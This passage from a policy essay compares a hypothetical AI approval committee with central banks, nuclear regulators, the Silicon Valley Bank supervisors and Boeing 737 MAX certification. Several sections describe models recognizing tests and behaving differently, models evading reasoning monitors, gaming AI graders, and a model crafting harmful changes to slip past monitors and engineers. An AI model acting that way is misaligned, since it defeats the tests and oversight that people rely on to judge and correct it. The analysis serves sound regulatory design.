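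Lobbying is also more of a problem when the goal is vague. Bailey observed that financial stability policy uses many separate tools, each affecting particular firms, and that a firm can argue that any one of them isn't essential. Lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when regulators should be building defences for the next one. In September, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (Bailey, 2026) described critics who think central banks are too close to finance and financial firms that think regulation has gone too far. Bailey conceded that criticism from both sides does not prove a central bank right. No published figure could settle whether it is right.

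Bailey tentatively suggested narrowing the goal of financial stability mainly to protecting the face value of money, rather than what it will buy, which is the goal of price stability. A pound in one bank account would then always be worth the same as a pound in another, and people would notice at once if it weren't. Bailey left open whether this goal is enough, because a country could have safe deposits and still have a financial system that served households and businesses badly in other ways.

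An AI approval committee would be in much the same position as a financial stability regulator. It would try to prevent accidents that might never have happened anyway, and its decisions would affect particular companies, each with reasons why its agent was safe. Whether the committee could still have an objective that can be monitored depends on what the legislature chose to measure. The legislature could set a ceiling on the yearly probability of catastrophe, a maximum rate of incidents, or minimum test scores.

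### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

The hypothetical committee's legal ceiling was a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 100 people. Leaving aside who should choose the figure, this is a good statement of purpose because it is a rule for the objective, specifies the harm people fear, and is easy for a voter to understand. However, it is hard to tell whether the committee is staying below the ceiling.

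Statisticians have a shortcut for records that contain no accidents. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of ending in an accident, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance of *n* trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that the record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the one that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

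(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3/300, or 1 in 100.

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent for running local power grids causes a serious accident less than once in 1,000 system-years, where a system-year is one copy of the agent running for one year. The company would need about 3,000 system-years without a serious accident, which would take a hundred copies 30 years. If one accident happened, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 system-years.

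The committee's ceiling is far harder to verify because it applies to the whole country. If 1,000 copies are running, each can have at most a one in 10 million chance per year of causing the catastrophe. Showing that takes 30 million system-years, or 30,000 years with 1,000 copies running. A million copies would collect data 1,000 times faster, but each would also have to be 1,000 times safer, so it would still take 30,000 years.

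A bad committee could therefore look fine for a long time. If it allowed ten times the risk the law permits, it would still have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in its first decade.

### Copies of one model

Even the figure of 3,000 system-years is too optimistic if the systems are copies of the same model, because copies are not independent trials.

Suppose 3,000 copies run local grids, and the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail, but only in a kind of nationwide heatwave that comes once in 20 years. The average failure rate is one in 20 system-years, 50 times the limit of one in 1,000. But 95% of years have no such heatwave, so the company would probably complete its 3,000 clean system-years in the first year and present them as proof of safety. Those system-years would in effect be a single trial, because every copy would have gone through the same year without a heatwave.

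A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations. With a correlation of only 0.01, 3,000 copies in one group are equivalent to about 97 independent observations. The upper bound on the accident rate is then about 3%, rather than the 0.1% from the simple calculation.

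Human operators also share habits and training, but 3,000 of them will not all misread the same dial the same way on the same afternoon. A regulator could recover some independence by requiring trials in different regions, seasons and software environments, or by having several companies' models do the same job, but these measures would still miss any flaw that no trial triggered.

The AI model also changes during the trial. If a company replaces its model every two months, it would need to run 18,000 copies at once to complete 3,000 system-years with any one version. A clean record on the approval rung also partly reflects the mistakes that people caught, so the committee has to judge what will happen when people stop checking.

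### Counting incidents

The legislature might instead limit something common enough to count, for example by allowing at most five incidents per million agent actions. An incident could be any action that a person had forbidden or that cost somebody more than £10,000. Statisticians could publish the rate every month, and it would rise and fall as inflation does.

Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. In the hypothetical trial with 200 planted changes, engineers who had to approve each change missed 12, so their true miss rate is between about 3% and 10%. Engineers who had an hour to object missed 50, so theirs is between about 19% and 32%. Because these ranges don't overlap, a trial of perhaps a few weeks could show that engineers catch fewer harmful changes when they have an hour to object than when they must approve each one.

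But a low rate of small failures may be weak evidence of the chance of a large one. No bank insured by the US government failed in 2005 or 2006, and more than 400 failed between 2008 and 2012. The banks had avoided small failures during a housing boom that was making a large one more likely.

An incident rate is also easy to improve without making anything safer. A company with ten incidents in a million actions could have its agents perform nine million more harmless actions, such as checking calendars, and report one incident per million. In a simple count, a misdirected invoice and last July's break-in at Hugging Face are one incident each. Weighting incidents by severity would be better, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

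The data would come largely from the companies, and the company that looked hardest would report the most incidents. Price statisticians don't have this problem, because they can see what a shop charges. OpenAI has taken a useful step by monitoring all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. But it reported that this model's monitorability, roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, was lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. If reported incidents then fell, the model might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more.

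### Test scores and Goodhart's law

The great advantage of test scores is that they are available before the committee decides. A law could require the committee to approve any agent that scores at least 99% on a list of safety tests.

In Tucker's terms, this would be a rule for the instrument, and it would leave the committee with almost nothing to decide. The legislature would also have to amend the law whenever a test went out of date, perhaps several times a year for AI. It would be better to treat scores as Tucker advises treating interest-rate formulas. The committee would publish the scores it normally expects and explain any decision that departed from them.

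Either way, the scores would start to matter a great deal to the companies, which tends to make a measure less reliable. The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England thought they had found a steady relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates that would help the Bank control the money supply. The relationship broke down after the government loosened its controls on bank lending in 1971. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

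Britain soon provided another example, by targeting growth in the money supply when it was no longer a good guide to inflation. For much of the 1970s the government penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing loans that companies' customers and investors made outside the banking system, which did not count as deposits. The government scrapped the penalty in June 1980, just after setting a target of 7 to 11% for growth in the money supply. Lending then moved back onto the banks' books, and the money supply grew far faster than the target. Inflation still fell, from about 18% in 1980 to about 5% in 1983.

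Inflation targets have held up better than money targets, partly because the businesses that set prices, such as supermarkets, gain nothing by changing them to help the Bank of England hit its target. AI companies, by contrast, build the models being tested and can keep adjusting them until they pass. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a commentator who follows AI releases closely, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it is what Goodhart's law would predict for a model whose training relied heavily on such graders.

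### Models that recognize tests

A test is also less useful if the model can recognize it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually detect it in the reasoning text a model generates before it acts, which may include a comment that the scenario looks artificial. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length, according to the news site Forkast.

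OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 17 November, reports more signs of it in the next version. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action 1% of the time when it treats a situation as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 41% of tests, testers will see a failure rate of 0.59%. If the next version differs only in recognizing 90% of tests, they will see 0.1%. A committee that required a rate below 0.2% would reject the old version and approve the new one, even though the two are equally dangerous.

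This example assumes the worst case, because a model can notice a test without behaving any differently, and the 41.1% figure measures only noticing. The true rate of noticing could be higher, since a model may also notice a test without writing that down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder, so he reads equal scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind. A committee that had to rely on the scores could not tell whether he is right.

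Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. The equivalent for AI is to watch what agents do in real work. Forkast reports that monitors which looked only at actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to follow. But a dangerous action in real work does real damage, which tests are supposed to avoid.

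### Capabilities that outgrow their tests

Measuring what AI can do should be easier than measuring whether it will behave, but measuring capability is getting harder too. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

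METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, ideally by paying people to do it, which is affordable for a one-hour task but expensive for a two-week one. Most of the tasks that influenced the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones as the models improved.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon behind a reported 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months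 to grow by that factor. If a law banned agents with a horizon above 24 hours from some kind of work, the committee might therefore apply it months early or late.

Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

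Completing a task half the time is also the wrong standard for an approval committee. The committee would want to know whether an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000, and a few hundred tasks are too few to show that. By the 3/n rule, a model that passed all 228 tasks might still fail more than 1% of the time.

Judgment is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software cannot mark such work, so METR has to rely on experts' opinions. Yet an agent that acts alone needs judgment above all, because it has to know when to stop and ask.

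### How nuclear regulators check a number they can't observe

Nuclear regulators have faced the rare-event problem for decades and still use numerical goals. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. This limit is about one in two million per person per year. The commission also uses a more practical benchmark, that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

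Nobody waits 30,000 years to check. Engineers break a disaster into steps, estimate each step from data on ordinary equipment, and multiply. They call this probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

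1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000

The calculation also tells engineers what to fix. A third generator would help much more than a slightly better second one.

Its main weakness is the same as with copies of one model: failures can share a cause. If one in 20 generator failures has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as bad fuel, the risk rises to about 1 in 140,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. With Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five cores have been damaged in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one event, the rate is about one per 6,700. Both rates are worse than the American benchmark of one per 10,000, although the comparison is unfair in some ways because it mixes old and new designs and countries with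 very different rules. The true rate is also very uncertain because there have been so few accidents.

AI companies could use this method for the equipment and people around a model. They can measure how often monitoring software and engineers miss a planted attack, and how long an emergency stop takes. Suppose the software misses 10% of harmful changes and engineers with an hour to object miss 25%. If these failures are independent, 2.5% of harmful changes get past both. But they may not be independent, because a model, unlike a diesel generator, can try to cause them. A model trying to get a harmful change through would write one that looked innocent to both the software and the engineers, so the true figure could be close to 10%.

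The model itself is harder to analyse. Engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, and they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model can go wrong, and a list for one model might not fit the next. A risk estimate of one in 10,000 would therefore depend heavily on the assumptions behind it. The companies would have the most data for making the estimate and the most to gain from a low one.

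Nuclear plants must also meet detailed requirements that an inspector can check, and the 1986 policy did not make the safety goals a sole basis for licensing. Similarly, Tucker wants the law to set a monitorable standard for how resilient the whole banking system must be. A regulator can work out whether banks have enough capital to survive losses as bad as those of 2008, even though it can't observe the probability of a crisis.

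An AI law could do the same. Besides a ceiling on risk, it could require that a power grid keep running if every copy of an agent fails at once, and that people be able to stop all the copies within a minute. The committee's staff could check both in unannounced drills and publish the results. The drills would not show whether the yearly risk was one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The public would have to trust the committee's own estimate of that risk, whereas it can judge the Bank of England by inflation figures that another body produces.

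## Setting one rate for everyone versus licensing a few companies

A committee that can't measure its risks precisely will sometimes decide wrongly, so it matters how easily it can undo a decision. Interest rate changes are small and easy to reverse. Approving one company's AI system may be a large step, and the approval gets harder to withdraw as more people depend on the system.

### A rate rise and its reversal

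On 7 April 2011 the European Central Bank raised its main interest rate from 1% to 1.25%, the first rise in almost three years. Oil was expensive, inflation was above target, and the bank wanted to return to normal rates after the financial crisis. The bank raised the rate again in July, to 1.5%. But several euro area governments were struggling to borrow, and the economy was about to shrink.

The bank cut the rate to 1.25% on 3 November, at its first meeting under a new president, Mario Draghi. Very few analysts had expected the cut, according to Currency Thoughts' *First ECB Rate Cut since May 2009* (2011). *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2011) announced another cut on 8 December, back to 1%. The Star's *The European Central Bank should get over itself* (2017) calls the reversal embarrassing and argues that the bank had raised rates too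 soon. The bank could reply that the debt crisis got much worse over the summer.

The episode lasted eight months. A household with a €200,000 loan whose rate exactly followed the bank's would have paid about €500 extra. The cuts couldn't repair all the damage, since a firm that went bankrupt in October did not reopen in December, but the bank could lower the rate without anyone having to rebuild anything first.

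### A permission that is hard to take back

Suppose the hypothetical approval committee lets one company's agent run local power grids on the objection rung, where the agent acts unless a person stops it in time. Forty grid operators adopt it, and each cuts its night shift from twelve controllers to four. The next winter, engineers discover that the agent misjudges demand when the neighbouring grid also uses it, because each copy assumes the other will have spare power. Two cities nearly lose power.

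In one afternoon, the committee votes unanimously to return to the approval rung, where a person has to approve each action. But the operators now need 320 more controllers, and the training schools produce 20 a month, so carrying out the decision takes 16 months. Until then, the operators can either keep using an agent with a known flaw or have four tired people approve what twelve used to, and those four would soon start approving actions without checking them.

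The software is easy to switch off, as Anthropic showed in June when it disabled two models within hours, but replacing the people whose work the agent took over is slow. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't switch the model off, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

When an agent can be withdrawn only slowly, the right initial decision changes. Suppose a sound agent saves the operators £10 million a month in total. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that appears only after the operators have cut their staff. The flaw would take a month to notice and would cost £50 million a month until they stopped using the agent. Six more months of testing would reveal the flaw in advance. The table ignores any savings from a flawed agent.

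| Choice | Expected savings over six months | Expected cost of the flaw | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for six months first | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Approve now, if withdrawal is immediate | 0.9 × £10m × 6 = £54m | 0.1 × £50m × 1 = £5m | +£49m |
| Approve now, if withdrawal takes 16 months | £54m | 0.1 × £50m × 17 = £85m | −£31m |

The agent and the odds are the same in both approvals, but the committee should approve at once only if it can withdraw the permission quickly. Approving at once breaks even when withdrawal takes just under ten months. An approval committee often can't act on weak evidence and correct itself later, as rate-setters can.

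Some steps toward AI autonomy are much easier to reverse than others. A company that lets its own agents edit code without approval can usually start requiring approval again the same day if it still employs the engineers who can review the edits.

### A central bank's other job

Many central banks also supervise individual banks. Supervisors examine a bank's records, grade its management and finances, and order it to fix whatever is wrong. This work resembles AI approvals much more closely than rate-setting does.

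| | Setting an interest rate | Supervising a bank | Approving an AI autonomy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Everyone | One bank | One company's system |
| Main evidence | Public statistics | The bank's confidential records | The company's confidential tests and logs |
| Who lobbies | Borrowers and savers, who want opposite things | The bank | The company and its customers |
| Correcting a mistake | Another vote | Hard once depositors lose confidence | Hard once customers depend on the system |

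Confidentiality makes supervisors hard to judge from outside. The public could see how supervisors had overseen Silicon Valley Bank only because the bank failed. The Federal Reserve then reviewed its supervision and published material it normally keeps secret because the events were exceptional, as it explained in its *Preface* (2023).

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and cost $100 is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to above 4.5% in less than a year, creating the danger that its own bank supervisors were supposed to watch for.

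About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

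Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision at the time, led a review that came out seven weeks later. It has four main findings, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*:

1. The bank's board and managers failed to manage their risks.
2. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.
3. When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
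4. Looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision, which followed a 2018 law, got in the way.

Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, while repeatedly recording weaknesses in how it handled risk. In March 2019 they wrote that it still needed to make "significant efforts" but did not change the rating, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They noticed problems with its interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank, but it failed before they finished. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, highlights a passage about an informal enforcement action that took more than seven months to draft.

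When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). The supervisors therefore knew a good deal about its problems, but Barr's review team concluded that they had been "too deliberative" and had kept collecting evidence until everyone agreed.

The bank also controlled some of the numbers used to measure its risk. In April 2022, when it was over its own limit on interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money with it. This brought the reported risk back within the limit without reducing the actual risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An AI company could similarly make itself look safer by changing how it counts incidents.

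The fourth finding is still in dispute. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old job, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. The consultants found that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and that the looser rules did not cause the delay. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the consultants blamed a culture in which examiners felt it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

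Neither review came from a neutral party. Barr took over supervision in July 2022, after the rules had changed, and Bowman had voted for the changes. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators also objected that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the changes. Each review's conclusion about deregulation suited the person who had ordered the review. But both reviews found that supervisors saw serious problems and were slow to act. That finding deserves more trust because it reflected badly on Barr, who had been in charge of those supervisors for the bank's last eight months.

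The examiners' caution at Silicon Valley Bank is a warning for AI. When a nervous official delays, a company that still needs permission to act has to wait, but one that already has permission carries on. The bank already had permission, and so does any AI system that has been approved.

The speed of AI progress would make this harder. Silicon Valley Bank's assets doubled roughly every 15 months, and its supervisors fell behind. AI models' time horizons are doubling about four times as fast.

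### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new plane, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

The plane had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots asking it to. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

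Al Jazeera's *US transport department faults aviation body over Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the department's inspector general found the FAA had not fully understood the MCAS software. Yet the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. That process did not deal well with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the people who knew how much MCAS had changed worked for Boeing. In AI terms, Boeing had given a system more power to act without human consent, and the regulator had approved the change without clearly understanding it.

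The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation Committee were harsher in their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" that they attributed to regulatory capture. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the passage and adds that the staff accused the FAA of delegating much of its oversight to Boeing.

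Boeing also hid a fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots for over a year, according to a letter to the inspector general from DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House investigation. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the planes, and Boeing kept building them that way after it discovered the problem.

Delegation puts the employees who do the checking in an awkward position, because Boeing pays them to find problems that could delay its own work. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of undue pressure on these employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That amount equals about eleven minutes of Boeing's 2020 revenue.

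An approval committee would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests limiting that delegation. Companies can run the tests, but the committee's own staff should understand any change that gives a system more power to act alone, and the law should require a new approval whenever that power grows.

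### Why a few rich companies make capture more likely

Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the companies it regulates, usually without bribery. Officials may hope for a better-paid job at one of the companies, or spend so much time with its staff that they come to see things the same way.

The companies have a stronger incentive to lobby for a lax decision than members of the public have to oppose it. Suppose the decision is worth $2 billion to four AI companies and exposes 330 million Americans to a risk that costs each of them $10. The public loses $3.3 billion, more than the companies gain, so the decision is bad. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars lobbying for it, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon opposing it to save $10. An interest-rate decision is less exposed to this kind of lobbying because it can't favour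 one company, and because savers want higher rates while borrowers want lower ones.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, says companies can gain influence over a regulator by out-lobbying consumer groups, hiring the regulator's staff and paying for its work. By one 2022 estimate, fees from drug companies fund 65% of the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. His former colleagues could see that an ex-regulator might expect such a position, though this doesn't show that he did Pfizer any favours.

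An AI regulator would also have a conflict of interest over computing power. It needs large amounts to test frontier models, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products that it would have to regulate.

Most of this is worse when there are only a few companies. If there are four, a specialist who annoys them all may have annoyed every likely future employer. The regulator also has few companies to compare each one with, and refusing one might remove a quarter of the market's supply. But the companies are rivals, so each has a reason to point out when another is getting away with something.

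Companies can also complain about individual officials. In early 2026, senators asked Fed Vice Chair Bowman about reports that she might have pressured or removed bank examiners after bank executives complained to her (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, 2026). The reports remain unproven, but they point to a gap in the central-bank model, which usually gives long terms and protection from dismissal only to the people who vote. An approval committee's examiners would need protection too.

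### Continuous supervision

Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously, not just when a bank submits an application. They can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff whenever they like. They read some reports daily and others quarterly, and occasionally investigate one subject in depth. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important American banking groups. In 2025 Peter Wills proposed similar supervision for frontier AI developers, in which supervisors could delay, change or undo a model's deployment.

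The main argument for continuous supervision is that AI systems change between approvals. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that certifying a model once fails for this reason, and they would instead certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring. They point out that outside evaluators now see only what a company chooses to show them, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. They want multiyear agreements that guarantee access, including to models a company uses only internally. Continuous supervision also lets supervisors ask questions that a company hasn't prepared for, unlike a test it knows is coming.

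Supervision would be affordable because there are so few companies. Five companies with 20 supervisors each would need 100 people, who would cost $100 million a year even at $1 million each. Good pay would also make jobs at AI companies less tempting to supervisors.

Supervisors don't always need to work inside the company. The main supervisor of American national banks keeps staff permanently at the largest ones, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. With AI, security is a reason to do the most sensitive work on site. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Supervisors who examine a model on the company's computers don't need to take a copy away.

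Constant contact makes capture more likely, so Wills suggests several safeguards:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- examining the same question at several companies at once
- having other organizations review the supervisors' work
- giving responsibility to overlapping agencies, so that a company would have to win over more than one
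- appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions

The waiting period may lead the best specialists to refuse the job, because their knowledge of frontier AI could be out of date after three years away. Examining several companies at once looks more promising, because it lets supervisors compare them and rely less on any one company's account.

None of these safeguards would have helped much with Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had broad access and had issued many warnings. Part of the remedy is to set in advance what happens if a company doesn't fix a problem, so that enforcement doesn't depend on an examiner's courage. For example, if a problem with an AI agent remained unfixed 60 days after a warning, the agent could automatically move down a rung unless the committee voted otherwise.

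### Trial periods and expiring permissions

A committee can also make its permissions more like interest-rate changes, smaller and easier to reverse.

In the power grid example, the committee could have started with two pairs of neighbouring operators instead of all forty. The flaw would probably have appeared in the first winter, and the operators would have had to bring back 32 controllers instead of 320. A trial with four isolated grids would not have revealed the flaw, because the agent failed only when a neighbouring operator also used it. No trial this small could rule out very rare accidents.

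Permissions could also expire. If the grid permission lasted a year, the committee would have to vote to continue it, so a hesitant committee would by default withdraw the agent instead of leaving it in place. The European Union does something similar with medicines for urgent needs. It can authorize one before the usual evidence is complete, but the authorization lasts a year at a time, and the company has to keep supplying data.

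An expiry date does little if operators can't work without the permission. Forty operators that no longer had night staff would tell the committee that it had to renew, and they would be right. The permission must therefore also require operators to keep enough trained people to return to the next lower level of autonomy within a month, and to prove in drills that they can. If this cost £3 million of the £10 million monthly saving, approving at once would be expected to save about £38 million over six months, against an expected loss of £10 million from the flaw. That is £28 million better than waiting, whereas approving without the condition was £31 million worse.

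Companies will resist paying people to stand by, and the standby staff will get out of practice. Neither condition helps once a company has published a model's weights, so the committee would have to treat publication as permanent and ask for much stronger evidence first.

### Across borders

A country's inflation mostly harms its own people. Turkey's interest rate cuts in 2021 hurt Turks but had little effect on prices in neighbouring countries. A government therefore has good reason to run its monetary policy well whatever other governments do.

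With AI, a country can keep the gains from a risky permission while other countries bear part of the harm. Suppose a permission is worth $10 billion to the country that grants it and causes expected harm of $30 billion worldwide, a fifth of it at home. The country gains $10 billion and loses $6 billion, so it goes ahead, and the world is $20 billion worse off. A stricter country that refuses the same permission gives up the gain and still suffers some of the harm from its neighbour's permission.

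A national committee can control what runs on its own territory. It could refuse to let any company's agent, foreign or domestic, run local power grids. But it has no authority over a foreign company that lets agents design their successors in a foreign data centre. Letting agents design their successors may be the most dangerous step, and strict rules at home could push more of that work abroad.

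One reply is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's approvals so that a company doesn't have to apply everywhere. Access to all the members' markets would give companies a reason to accept strict rules. Aviation has long worked roughly like this, with most regulators relying heavily on the approval of the country where a plane was designed. It also let other countries act when the American regulator was slow. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, a day before the United States. Europe then did its own review and kept the plane grounded for about two months longer.

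Mutual recognition could also lower standards, because companies would apply to whichever member was most lenient. Members would need a common minimum standard, as bank supervisors have had for capital since 1988, and the right to stop recognizing a regulator they no longer trusted. Nguyen and colleagues expect American allies to be reluctant to accept the judgments of an industry-funded American body, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start. A country that stayed outside could still approve whatever it liked for its own developers, and members could do little except bar those developers' systems from their markets.

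## Choices about who gains, who loses and who holds power

The democratic case for central bank independence depends on elected politicians making the value choices, such as how much inflation a country should accept, while experts make the technical choices about how to meet those goals. If the experts' choices also decide who gets richer or who holds power, it matters much more that nobody elected them.

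*The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (De Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020) traces this division to the economics of the 1980s. Many governments had concluded that monetary policy could not permanently raise output or employment, so stable prices seemed the only sensible goal. The central bank had one tool, the short-term interest rate, and in theory only one setting suited the economy, which left officials few political choices. This was always a simplification, since rate-setters decide how quickly to bring inflation down, and it became much less accurate when central banks began buying bonds on a huge scale.

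### Creating money to buy bonds

In March 2009 the Bank of England cut Bank Rate to 0.5% but still expected spending to be too weak to keep inflation at 2%. It thought it could cut little further, so it turned to quantitative easing (QE), creating new money to buy financial assets. Almost all of the assets were gilts (British government bonds).

Suppose a pension fund sells the Bank £10 million of gilts. The Bank pays with newly created reserves, the digital money that commercial banks hold with it, and the fund ends up with £10 million in its bank account. The fund does not want that much cash, so it buys company bonds and shares. The sellers then have cash to invest too, and the prices of many assets rise. A gilt that pays £4 a year yields 4% if it costs £100 but only 3.2% if it costs £125, so higher bond prices mean lower long-term interest rates. Companies can then borrow more cheaply,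 and people who own assets feel richer and spend more.

The Bank of England's *The Distributional Effects of Asset Purchases* (2012) estimates that the first £200 billion of purchases raised output by 1.5 to 2% and inflation by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points at their peak. By May 2012 the Bank had bought £325 billion. To do as much by cutting Bank Rate, it would have needed a cut of 2.5 to 5 percentage points, which was impossible because the rate was already 0.5%. The programme eventually reached £895 billion, about 40% of Britain's annual output, according to Lastra.

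### Who gained

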